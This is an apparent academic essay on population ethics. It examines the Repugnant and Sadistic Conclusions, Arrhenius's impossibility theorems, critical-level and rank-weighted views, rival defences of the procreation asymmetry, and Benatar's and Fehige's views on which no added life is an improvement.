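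The total view directly implies this conclusion, even without enormous populations. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at welfare level 10 with 101 people at level 1. The totals are 100 and 101, so the second population is better on the total view.

The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) notes that the paradox assumes we can compare any two populations. Someone who thinks only that A+ is not worse than A could reply that the two are incomparable, in which case B need not be better than A. Someone with a two-way preference cannot give this reply, because they think each extra person makes the world better and therefore that A+ is better than A.

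The argument also assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A. Larry Temkin suggested in 1987 that we could block the Repugnant Conclusion by rejecting transitivity. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) discusses his suggestion and encodes the paradox for a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof.

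Giving up transitivity would be costly for an agent that has to act on its preferences. Suppose it prefers A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B. It should be willing to pay a small fee to swap A for A+, another to swap A+ for B, and a third to swap B for A. It would then have A again but less money, and it would be willing to repeat the same trades.

### The same argument without the restriction to happy lives

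The first step of the paradox relies on the Mere Addition Principle, which is the monotone principle restricted to lives worth living. A monotone agent accepts the principle without that restriction, which makes its position much worse.

Suppose we add 200 people with well-being −100 to the original 100 people with well-being 100. A monotone agent cannot count this as a loss. The 300 people now have an average well-being of about −33. If the agent agrees that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, it must prefer 300 people at −30 to this mixed population. It therefore prefers 300 people whose lives are worth not living to the original 100 very happy people.

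Under the two-way preference, the first step of this argument fails, because each person at −100 makes the world worse. The people in the conclusion of Parfit's argument have little to be glad about, but their lives are still worth living.

### What a critical level costs

The critical-level view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = 10, the value of the population in Parfit's argument rises for the first four rounds, from 9,000 to about 22,400, then starts to fall. After seven rounds it is below zero, because everyone's well-being is by then below 10.

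But a large enough population just above the critical level can still rank above any population in bliss. The hundred people at 100 have a total value of 9,000, and 9,001 people at 11 have a total value of 9,001. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at 11 is. We could make it less repugnant by raising c, but Sakamoto points out that a higher c causes the opposite problem. If c is 60, one person at 60 has a value of 0 and a million people at 59 have a total value of −1,000,000, so the view ranks one very good life above a million that are almost as good.

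A positive critical level also leads to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. With a critical level of 10, adding one person at −5 lowers the value of the world by 15, while adding ten people at +5 lowers it by 50. The view therefore ranks adding the one unhappy person above adding the ten happy ones.

The same reasoning applies to whole populations. A million people in torment, each at −100, have a total value of −110 million. Twenty-three million people with lives worth living, each at +5, have a total value of −115 million, so the second population is worse on this view.

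*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that the Sadistic Conclusion may be less of a threat to critical-level views than it appears. On these views, creating the person at −5 is worse than creating nobody, and creating the ten happy people is worse still. This ranking is still hard to believe, because each of the ten, unlike the person at −5, would have reason to be glad to exist.

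The average view has the same problem. In Sakamoto's example, ten people each have a welfare level of 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

Someone with a transitive two-way preference can never reach the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that adding unhappy people is sometimes better than adding happy people. If adding happy people always makes a world better and adding unhappy people always makes it worse, then adding happy people must be the better of the two. Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion is therefore a reason to keep the two-way preference, though the Repugnant Conclusion remains the main reason to doubt it.

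### What the two-way preference leaves open

The two-way preference determines only whether adding a single life makes a world better or worse, not by how much. The total view also determines how much, by assuming that the value of a world is the sum of what each life contributes, that a unit of happiness always cancels a unit of suffering, and that a life contributes the same amount whoever else exists. Someone with a two-way preference can reject any of these assumptions.

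The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a formula that weights people's well-being by rank before adding it up. It ranks the happy people from best off to worst off and multiplies their well-being by 1, k, k², k³ and so on, where k is between 0 and 1. It treats the unhappy people the same way, starting with the worst off. With k = ½, two people at 10 and 6 have a value of 10 + 3 = 13. Adding a happy person reduces the weight of the happy people ranked below, but the new person's contribution is always larger than this loss. Adding an unhappy person always lowers the total for the corresponding reason.

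Sider's formula therefore has the two-way pattern but avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so the two-way preference alone does not commit anyone to that conclusion. With k = ½, any number of people at welfare 1 have a combined value of less than 2, so they can never outweigh one person at 100.

Sider did not endorse the formula, because it favours the best off. It gives two people at 10 a value of 15, but one at 13 and one at 5 a value of 15.5, even though the second pair has less total welfare and is less equal. Arrhenius adds a case, which he credits to Krister Bykvist, in which everyone lives in hell and we can add two people, one with a life barely worth living and one in the same hell as everyone else. If ten people already live at −100, the newcomer at +1 gets full weight but the newcomer at −100 counts for only about −0.1, so the formula recommends creating both.

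If happiness and suffering trade off at a fixed rate, a harsher result follows, which Arrhenius (2011) calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. A population of excellent lives, however large, would be worse than one with any number of terrible lives, provided the second also had enough lives barely worth living. For example, a thousand people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100,000. A thousand people at −100 and 200,001 people at 1 have a total of 100,001, so the second population is better on the total view.

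Vinding considers this more important than the original Repugnant Conclusion, because choices about the future will involve trade-offs between happiness and extreme suffering. He reports that MacAskill regards it as the strongest objection to the view MacAskill himself favours. The problem would remain even if suffering counted three times as heavily as happiness, which is roughly the weight the average survey participant gave it, though the number of barely happy people required would rise from 200,001 to 400,001.

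We could rank worlds by their total suffering and use happiness only to break ties. This still counts happy lives for and unhappy lives against, since adding a happy person raises total happiness without changing total suffering. But it implies that adding one person with a welfare of −1 is worse than losing any number of blissful lives.

Parfit considered a less extreme option, on which extra happiness matters less and less as the population grows, but extra suffering always matters just as much. He rejected it because it implies that a good civilisation can become bad by growing, even if the proportion of miserable people stays the same. Suppose the total value of happiness can never exceed a million, and is close to that limit once a billion happy people exist. Suppose also that one person in every million has a life with a value of −100. A civilisation of a billion people then has a value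 of about 900,000, but one of 20 billion has a value of about −1,000,000.

This also violates independence, the assumption that a ranking of two groups does not change when the same people join both. Rusonik and Gilboa call a version of it the "Union" axiom and use it to derive a utilitarian sum. Independence is appealing because a choice about whom to create here should not depend on how many people live in a distant galaxy. Sider's formula also violates it. With k = ½, two people at 7 are better than one person at 10, by 10.5 to 10. If someone at 8 exists either way, the person at 10 becomes the better addition, by 14 to 13.25.

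Keeping independence also has a drawback. Suppose adding a life at some well-being level c would make at least one population neither better nor worse. Sakamoto proves that, given independence, the same is true of every population. We can then add enough lives at c to a population in bliss that spreading the well-being equally brings everyone close to c. If equality does no harm and raising everyone's well-being is an improvement, a large enough population just above c is better than any population in bliss.

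For someone with a two-way preference, c must be 0, because every life above 0 is an improvement and every life below 0 is a loss. Sakamoto's result then becomes the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, we could add 99,900 people at 0 to our hundred people at 100, which makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Sharing the well-being equally gives 100,000 people at 0.1, and 100,000 people at 0.2 would be better still.

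### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius and others have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain lists of plausible conditions. One of the simplest of these theorems matters most for the two-way preference. It shows that no transitive and complete ranking can satisfy the Mere Addition Principle, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and always place an equal population above an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

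One round of Parfit's argument shows why. Adding 9,900 people at welfare level 1 to a hundred people at level 100 brings the total to 19,900. Ten thousand people at level 2 have a total of 20,000 and are all equal, so this population is better. We can bring the final level as close to 0 as we like by making the added group larger and its members' lives worse.

A transitive two-way preference implies the Mere Addition Principle, since adding happy people one at a time makes things better at every step. Anyone who holds this preference must therefore either accept the Repugnant Conclusion or sometimes rank a population higher even though it is both less equal and worse off on average, as Sider's formula does. This argument doesn't need independence, because the two-way preference already implies that adding a happy life is an improvement whoever else exists.

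It is tempting to respond by denying that lives barely worth living make the world better. The theorem that Arrhenius published in 2000 shows that this doesn't solve the problem, because it does not assume the Mere Addition Principle. It requires only that a ranking of all populations meet three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
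- If adding people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad.
- For some number n, adding n very happy people and one slightly unhappy person is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with lives barely worth living.

Any such ranking implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or the claim that a population with equal well-being can be worse than a less equal one of the same size with lower average well-being. Critical-level views meet all three conditions and imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius acknowledges that the proof requires every pair of populations to be comparable, but he doubts that anyone who cares only about well-being could explain why some pairs would not be.

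His 2011 theorem shows that no ranking can meet all five of its conditions, even if some pairs are not comparable. It replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with one only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting the original Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to avoid the theorem's result. A transitive two-way preference guarantees the fourth condition.

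| Condition | Rough meaning | Two-way theories that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | An equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off. | None of those above |
| Non-Elitism | One person's slight loss is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. | Sider's formula |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | One person's slight loss is acceptable if enough other lives become excellent instead of barely worth living. | Sider's formula; suffering first |
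| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of terrible lives is at least as bad to add as any number of happy ones. | None |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives with any number barely worth living. | The total view |

The theorem applies equally to people with and without the two-way preference, so it does not refute that preference. But it shows that rejecting a fixed exchange rate to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion has its own drawbacks. Someone who ranks suffering first avoids that conclusion, but must refuse to make one unhappy person slightly worse off, even if this would turn a billion lives barely worth living into excellent ones.

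*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives the Repugnant Conclusion without any premise about adding lives to an existing population. It assumes that if everyone's well-being falls by a small step, enough extra people can make up for the loss. A larger population at well-being level 99 can then be better than one at 100, a still larger one at 98 can be better than that, and so on down to lives barely worth living. The number of extra people required can differ at each step, so the argument doesn't need a fixed exchange rate between well-being and numbers. The steps must be small, because it is much less plausible that numbers could make up for a large fall in well-being.

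Sakamoto constructs rankings that avoid both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions while meeting several standard conditions, such as treating everyone's well-being alike. Under one ranking, adding a single person with well-being of 0 could destroy most of the value of a galaxy with trillions of happy people. Under another, adding a person slightly below 0 would make the galaxy worse however much happier everyone else became. Sakamoto considers these rankings unacceptable and concludes that we have to compromise on some of the conditions.

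Greaves similarly concludes from the theorems that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. Many specialists now think that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has received too much attention. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021), including Greaves, Broome, MacAskill and Ng, argue that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics.

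If they are right, the Repugnant Conclusion is a weak reason to give up the two-way preference, especially since the best-known alternatives lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a stronger objection, but it applies to the rate at which the total view lets happy lives offset unhappy ones, not to the two-way preference itself.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson rejects the trade-offs that Arrhenius's theorems require, because he thinks a theory should not let benefits to some people make up for the suffering of others. He therefore regards all of the theorems as "non-issues" for views like his. He also suspects that people who find population ethics unsolved are more likely to publish on it, which would make its prospects look worse than they are. His position avoids the theorems only by rejecting at least one of their conditions. The condition about slight losses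 is hard to reject when the loss is a pinprick and the benefit is a billion excellent lives, but much easier to reject when the person who loses is already in agony.

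## The view that only unhappy lives give reasons

Many of the problems with adding up the value of lives come from counting each extra happy life as an improvement. If adding a happy life never made a world better, there would be little reason to think that enough lives barely worth living could outweigh a blissful population. One response is the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason to avoid creating unhappy lives but no reason to create happy ones.

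Jan Narveson first discussed the combination in 1967. In 1973 he wrote a slogan for it, which Broome quotes in *Should We Value Population?* (2005): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Jeff McMahan named this combination "the asymmetry" in 1981. Thornley distinguishes three versions that are easy to confuse.

| Version | A life not worth living | A life worth living |
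|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Creating it is wrong. | Not creating it is not wrong. |
| Reasons | Its badness is a strong moral reason not to create it. | Its goodness is no moral reason to create it. |
| Value | Creating it makes the world worse. | Creating it does not make the world better. |

Each version assumes that other things are equal, so that nobody except the new person gains or loses.

The version about wrongness is compatible with the whole two-way preference. A couple may think that the world would be better with their happy child in it, yet have no duty to produce one. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, reads the version about reasons almost as modestly, as denying only that a child's happiness could ground a duty. Creating a happy child might still be praiseworthy. Only the version about value conflicts with the two-way preference. It keeps the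 objection to unhappy minds but denies that adding a happy one lowers the loss.

The two halves of this view are hard to combine. Earl explains that if merely possible people don't matter morally, a child's future misery seems to give us no reason not to create the child. If they do matter, the child's future happiness seems to give us a reason to create the child. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) discusses a similar puzzle raised by Christopher Belshaw. If we have a reason not to start a life that we should end at once, we presumably also have a reason to start a good life that we should save at once.

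Melinda Roberts tries to keep both halves of the asymmetry by counting a person's loss only if it occurs in a world where that person exists. A miserable person's loss therefore counts, but the loss to a happy person who is never born does not. Earl objects that Roberts has no reason for this rule apart from the asymmetry itself.

### Broome on neutrality

Most people who think happy lives don't make the world better also think they don't make it worse. Broome finds this view attractive and points out how much we rely on it. For example, economists who put a value on road safety count the people it saves but not the descendants those people will have, although the descendants' total well-being will usually be much greater.

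The simplest way to understand neutrality is as equality of value. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a lifetime well-being of 80, or the same child with a lifetime well-being of 50. If adding a happy child is exactly as good as adding nobody, then:

Child at 80 = no child
No child = child at 50
So child at 80 = child at 50.

But the life at 80 is better for the child and worse for nobody. So at most one level of well-being can be exactly neutral, and a life above that level must make the world better, while a life below it must make the world worse.

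This is a serious problem for an agent that assigns a loss to each world. If adding a happy mind never changes the loss, the agent is indifferent between creating a child with a welfare of 50 and creating the same child with a welfare of 80. It will choose the worse life if doing so brings any small benefit elsewhere.

Broome considers a way out, which is that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces, and perhaps neither choice was better, though they were not exactly equal. If lives between 0 and 100 are neutral in this sense, creating the child at 80 and creating the child at 50 are both incomparable with having no child, but 80 is still better than 50. A single loss function can't represent this, because any two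 numbers are either equal or one is larger.

The escape also has a cost, which the following worlds illustrate.

| World | Man's well-being | Woman's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | She does not exist |
| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

B is not worse than A, because the woman's life is neutral. C is better than B, because it has more well-being and shares it equally. If C were worse than A, B would be too, so C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the man loses 20 and there is an extra neutral life. A loss plus something neutral should be a loss, so C should be worse than A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out harms, and it can cancel out benefits in the same way.

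Greedy neutrality matters in practice because many policies affect who is born. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and also to change how many people ever live. If the change in numbers is greedily neutral, it could cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming would not be bad overall. Broome finds this absurd and rejects the intuition as a claim about value, though he allows that it may be right as a claim about our responsibilities.

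Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends incomparability and argues that greediness is acceptable. On his account, two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. One person might reasonably prefer A because of the man's loss, and another might prefer C because of the woman's life. That makes the comparison between A and C less strange, but it gives up much of what made neutrality attractive, because someone who weighs the woman's life against the man's loss is no longer ignoring her life.

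### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick begins with reasons instead of value. He rejects the idea that well-being is something to promote, which would mean that a reason to give existing people more of it is also a reason to create new people who have it. This idea would be absurd for many other values. For example, we should treat one another justly, but this is no reason to create more people who would do the same.

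Frick's closest analogy is to promises. Knowing you can't keep a promise is a reason not to make it, but being able to keep it is not a reason to make it. The same asymmetry appears outside morality. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

To show that happy lives work the same way, Frick argues roughly as follows:

1. It matters that people have well-being only because the people themselves matter.
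2. People matter because of properties they have, such as the ability to have reasons and choose goals.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if Ada never exists, it doesn't matter morally that she lacks a happy life.
5. If there were a moral reason to create Ada because she would be happy, failing to create her would matter morally. So there is no such reason.

Frick explains the objection to creating unhappy lives with a conditional requirement. He argues that we have a moral reason to ensure that, if we create a person, their life is at least worth living. A couple can meet this requirement by having a happy child or no child, so it doesn't favour either option. But if the only child they could have is Tommy, whose life would be agony, they can meet it only by not having him.

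It matters that the reason applies to the whole conditional. Suppose the requirement were instead that if we create a person, we then have a reason to make that person's life worth living. The couple would acquire this reason only by creating Tommy, which would be too late for it to count against creating him.

Frick acknowledges that his requirement is asymmetrical, because failing to meet it counts against an option but meeting it doesn't count in the option's favor. He therefore relies on the separate argument about Ada to avoid assuming what he wants to prove. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones but still unsuccessful. They argue that it depends on a further asymmetry, which Frick doesn't explain and which in effect restates the original one.

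*Against Conditional Beneficence* makes a similar objection. Frick accepts that we can have a reason, for Tommy's sake, not to create him, even though he doesn't exist when we decide. It is enough that he would exist in the world we are considering. But Ada would also exist in the world where we created her, so her happiness could be a reason to favour that world. Frick's argument shows at most that nobody is deprived if Ada never exists, not that her existence would have nothing in its favour.

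*The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) challenges the analogies with promises and justice. One difference is that making and keeping a pointless promise does nobody any good, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. The analogy with promises therefore shows that some reasons are conditional in the way Frick describes, but not that reasons of well-being are.

Frick then derives the version about value from the version about reasons. On his account, which of two outcomes is better depends on our reasons for bringing about one rather than the other. He therefore challenges the principle that a comparison between two options can't depend on what other options are available, and this gives him a way to resolve the Mere Addition Paradox. But an agent that assigns a fixed loss to each world can't adopt this solution, because its ranking of two worlds never depends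 on what other options are available.

### Preventing the bad without promoting the good

Aaron (2023) explains the asymmetry more directly in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. On this view, there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad for people but none to promote what is good for them, whether or not they already exist. Tommy's misery is therefore a reason not to create him, but Ada's happiness is not a reason to create her.

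This view seems to leave us with no reason to choose the happier of two possible children. Suppose a couple will have either a child who lives 30 happy years or a different child who lives 70. Neither child would have a bad life, and the child who lived 30 years could not complain of missing the other child's life. Aaron responds by counting unfulfilled potential as a misfortune. A life of 30 years falls further short of what a human life can be, so the couple have a reason to avoid it. The same misfortune gives us reasons to improve existing people's lives.

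Aaron measures potential by what is possible for the kind of being, not for the individual. Otherwise, a child born with an incurable condition that allowed only a contented dog's level of well-being might have no unfulfilled potential. In another example, we can create either a thousand crabs with mildly pleasant lives or a thousand humans whose lives contain only the same mild pleasures. Aaron thinks we have a reason not to create the humans, because they would miss so much of what humans can have.

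To avoid implying that nobody should have children, Aaron holds that happiness can justify the bad parts of a life but isn't a reason to create that life. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, similarly holds that future happiness can make creating a life permissible but not required.

Aaron's rankings also depend on the available options. If the only options are having no child and having one who would live 30 happy years, neither is morally preferable. If a third option is added, having a child who would live 70 happy years, then having the child who would live 30 is worse than having none. Aaron replies that ordinary morality has the same feature. If preventing one miserable life would require a great enough sacrifice, we may do nothing. If the same sacrifice could prevent two, we may still do nothing, but it would be perverse to make the sacrifice and prevent only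 one.

This is a good defence of option-dependence in judging people's actions. It is less convincing for an onlooker's preference between two worlds, because the onlooker makes no sacrifice that could be wasted.

Tamras (2025), in *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, argues that a possible child's well-being can enable, disable or strengthen other reasons for having the child, but is not itself a reason for or against doing so. For example, a couple's wish to raise a family might be a reason to have a child, but only if the child would have a good life. That reason might become stronger the happier the child would be.

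Tamras acknowledges that this account doesn't fully establish a moral reason not to create miserable lives. This is a large gap, because hardly anyone disputes the half of the asymmetry that objects to creating them. If a child's misery only disables the couple's reasons for having the child, they have no reason to go ahead but also no reason to refrain. The account also gives little support to the hope of an onlooker who has no plans to create a miserable mind but hopes that none exists in a distant galaxy.

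Other philosophers argue that creating Tommy harms someone, while not creating Ada harms nobody. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) describes a difficulty for theories based on harm. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare level of 50 or the same child with a welfare level of 80. Having the child at level 50 seems to harm the child, while having no child harms nobody, so the theory may imply that they should avoid creating a good life merely because it could have been better.

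In some theories, an act's moral status can depend on whether the agent performs it, because that determines who exists to be harmed. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The parent trap* that when some of the available options are wrong, all such theories in the literature can require people to create happy children, even if the parents would be worse off as a result.

### Chappell's explanation of the intuition

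Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that common sense doesn't support the asymmetry. People are right that nobody has a duty to have children, but they wrongly infer from this that there is nothing good about creating happy people. We also have no duty to give everything we can to the global poor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that helping them does no good.

Having children is extremely demanding. Pregnancy alone is arguably a greater burden than donating a kidney, and a duty to procreate would also intrude on deeply personal decisions. Not having a miserable child usually takes very little sacrifice, because no decent person wants one. This difference could explain why we have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones, even if happy and unhappy lives both give us reasons.

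Chappell tests the explanation with a case that removes the burden. A colony of flourishing people will appear in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks that you clearly have a reason not to eat the apple, and that eating it would probably be wrong. The case also avoids comparing a duty to act with a duty to refrain, since you only have to leave the apple alone for the colony to exist.

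The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's 'Rethinking the Asymmetry'* objects that even flourishing lives may contain suffering too terrible for their good parts to outweigh. We can avoid this objection by imagining that the colonists never suffer. A harder problem is that a colony contains more than happy individuals, and someone might want it to exist for its art or friendships. A single happy person with no culture or companions would therefore be a better test, though probably a less persuasive one.

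Earl points out two unwelcome implications of accepting reasons to create happy people. We might sometimes have to create a new person instead of relieving an existing person's suffering. Conscientious people who decide not to have children would also have to consider how happy those children would have been, and Earl thinks it would be obtuse to criticise anyone for failing to do this. Chappell's view can make both implications less severe if the reasons are weak and easily outweighed, but it can't avoid them entirely.

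Most respondents to Spears's survey thought a child's future happiness was relevant, which seems to support Chappell. *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* argues that confounding factors undermine the study. But it also warns that people can misinterpret their own intuitions and so adopt the asymmetry for the wrong reasons, which is close to Chappell's diagnosis.

### The sequence argument

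In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein (2024) argues that people who care about existing people are committed to caring about creating happy people. Suppose you can press two buttons. The first creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a 70-year-old stranger one more year of life. The second cancels the stranger's extra year and lets the new person live to 90.

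| Buttons pressed | Stranger | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No extra year | Doesn't exist |
| First only | One extra year | Lives happily to 70 |
| Both | No extra year | Lives happily to 90 |

The argument has three premises:

1. You should press the first button, even if you know that the second will then become available. It benefits the stranger, creates a happy person and harms nobody.
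2. Once the new person is certain to exist, you should press the second button, because 20 years for one person matter more than one year for another.
3. If you should press two buttons in turn, you should also press a single button with the same combined effects.

The only combined effect is that a happy person exists who would not have existed otherwise. So you should press a button that does nothing except create a happy person.

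The argument can also be made about value. If pressing both buttons is better than pressing only the first, and pressing only the first is better than pressing neither, then pressing both is better than pressing neither. This requires only that "better than" is transitive, with no premise about combining actions.

Someone who accepts greedy neutrality can reject the first premise. On that view, creating the new person is incomparable with creating nobody, and one extra year for a stranger may not be enough to change that. Adelstein replies that some benefit must be large enough. Suppose the first button gives an existing person 70 more happy years, and the second takes those years away and gives the new person 300 extra years. If both buttons are still worth pressing, the same conclusion follows.

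One could avoid even this version by assuming that well-being has an upper limit. Suppose nobody's well-being can exceed 100,000, and creating a happy person is an improvement only if existing people gain 50,000. Suppose also that we should redirect that gain to the new person only if they would receive four times as much. The new person would then need 200,000, which is over the limit. These numbers are consistent, but the only apparent reason to accept them is that they block the argument.

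A more natural reply is that you should look ahead. If you know that you will press the second button, then pressing the first will only create a happy person, which the asymmetry gives you no reason to do. Adelstein compares this reasoning to that of a woman who plans to have a baby because doing so will benefit a stranger. A friend offers to give the baby a benefit 20 million times as large instead. She agrees that accepting would be right, and therefore decides not to have the baby. It seems irrational to reject a plan because it would lead to a better opportunity.

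Frick's analogy with promises suggests a defence of looking ahead. Suppose making a pointless promise would earn a charity £10, but keeping it would cost the charity £10. You might have to keep the promise once you had made it, but you would have no reason to make it and keep it. However, if you made the promise and then stopped, you would have broken it, whereas stopping after Adelstein's first button leaves everyone well off. The defence also assumes that a new person's happiness resembles a kept promise, which Frick's critics deny.

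The argument is hardest to resist for an agent that assigns each world a fixed loss. Such an agent can't treat worlds as incomparable or let their ranking depend on which options are available. If it approves of each step in the argument, it must count the happy person's existence as an improvement. The argument is much weaker against the version of the view that concerns wrongness, since Adelstein claims only that we have some reason to create happy people, not a duty to.

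### Counting happy lives for less

McMahan, who named the asymmetry, now rejects its claim about happy lives. He replaces it with a weaker asymmetry, on which happy lives give us some reason to create them, but unhappy lives give us a stronger reason not to. For harms and benefits of the same size, he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

1. Not harming someone who will exist anyway.
2. Not creating someone who will suffer the harm.
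3. Benefiting someone who will exist anyway.
4. Creating someone who will enjoy the benefit.

McMahan thinks that the reason to provide a benefit is stronger if someone would otherwise be worse off, but that this makes little or no difference to the reason not to cause suffering. The gap between the two items about benefits is therefore larger than the gap between the two about harm, which is small.

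Chappell, who also accepts the weaker asymmetry, offers an explanation based on regret. Suppose we can either help Ann, who already exists, or create Ben, who would be happy. We might reasonably give Ben's interests less weight because he need never exist. If we help Ann, Ben never exists, and we have no reason to regret giving him less weight. But suppose we give less weight to the misery of Moe, another possible person, and create him to spare Ann a smaller harm. Moe then exists and his misery matters fully, so we will predictably regret our choice. If we should avoid predictable regret, we may discount a possible person's interest in existing but not their interest in never existing.

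As a preference about worlds, the weaker asymmetry is a two-way preference with unequal weights. Suppose happy lives count for half as much as unhappy ones, and v is the amount by which a life is above or below zero:

Adding a happy life changes the loss by −v/2.
Adding an unhappy life changes the loss by +v.

A life at +50 lowers the loss by 25, and a life at −50 raises it by 50. The agent still wants happy minds to exist and unhappy ones not to, but it needs two happy lives to make up for one equally unhappy life. This weighting also avoids Broome's problem with the child at 50 or 80, because the life at 50 lowers the loss by 25 and the life at 80 lowers it by 40.

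McMahan admits that this kind of view conflicts with some common intuitions. Most people think the reason to create a happier child instead of a less happy one is stronger than the reason to create a happy child instead of none. But with the weights above, choosing the child at 80 lowers the loss by 15 if the alternative is the child at 50, and by 40 if the alternative is no child. McMahan can't see how the common belief could be true, since creating a large good instead of none is a greater gain than creating it instead of a smaller one.

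He also worries that the weaker asymmetry may lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we give half weight to the good parts of a life and full weight to the bad parts. A life with 50 units of good and 40 of bad is worth living, but its weighted value is 25 − 40 = −15. A miserable life with 10 units of good and 50 of bad has a weighted value of 5 − 50 = −45. Creating four people with the better life, whose weighted values total −60, is then worse than creating one miserable person.

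In a related objection, Aaron argues that if happiness gives only a weak reason to create a life, and justifies the suffering in that life just as weakly, then we have a reason not to create some very good lives. To avoid this, one must hold that happiness justifies suffering more strongly than it gives reasons to create people. Critics find the same sort of gap suspicious in the full asymmetry.

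An agent can avoid both results by applying the weights to whole lives instead of their parts. The life with 50 units of good and 40 of bad is then worth +10 to the person who lives it, and adding it lowers the agent's loss by 5. Happiness offsets suffering at the full rate within a life but at half the rate between lives. One reason for the difference is that the person who suffers within a life also enjoys its happiness, whereas a miserable person gains nothing from someone else's happiness.

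## Views on which no added life is an improvement

McMahan worried about giving only half weight to the good parts of a life. If they get no weight, adding a life can never make the world better, and adding a life with anything bad in it makes the world worse. David Benatar and Christoph Fehige defend views of this kind, which have the never-better pattern, the reverse of the monotone pattern.

These views go well beyond the procreation asymmetry, which counts against creating a life only if that life would be bad overall. Nearly every life contains some pain or disappointment, so on these views nearly every new life makes the world worse.

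### Benatar's comparison of pleasure and pain

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into existence. Suppose Ada's life would be blissful apart from one headache. Benatar compares her existence with her non-existence in four parts.

| | Ada exists | Ada never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
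| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody is deprived of it |

Non-existence has an advantage in the first row, since Ada avoids the headache. Existence has no advantage in the second, since nobody misses the bliss if she never exists. Benatar concludes that it is better for Ada never to exist.

The table is easy to misread, as Lohmar explains in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*. Benatar considers both absences neutral in themselves, and does not think that people who never exist enjoy their freedom from pain. He claims that absent pain is better than present pain, while absent pleasure is worse than present pleasure only if someone is deprived of it. The argument depends on this claim about pleasure, because without it we would have to weigh Ada's bliss against her headache, and the bliss would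 easily outweigh it.

Benatar argues that the claim best explains four common judgements. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is strange to have a child for the child's benefit, but not strange to avoid having one for the child's sake. We can regret, for a child's sake, that we had the child, but not that we didn't. And we are sad for people who suffer in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

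These judgements have other possible explanations, including Frick's conditional reasons and Chappell's point about the burdens of having children. Lohmar also objects that the island example compares suffering that exists with happiness that doesn't. In a fairer comparison, we would learn that an island is uninhabited when miserable people might have lived there, and few of us would feel glad for them either.

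Even if Benatar's asymmetry argument works, it leaves open whether the harm of existing is minor or grave, as Hallich (2022) notes in *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry*, which defends the argument with qualifications. To show that the harm is grave, Benatar needs his separate argument that our lives are much worse than we think. Benatar also accepts that a life with pleasure and no pain at all would be neither a harm nor a benefit.

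### Fehige's satisfied preferences

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, reaches a similar result through a view he calls antifrustrationism. It holds that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as never having the preference, and that having an unsatisfied one is worse than either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

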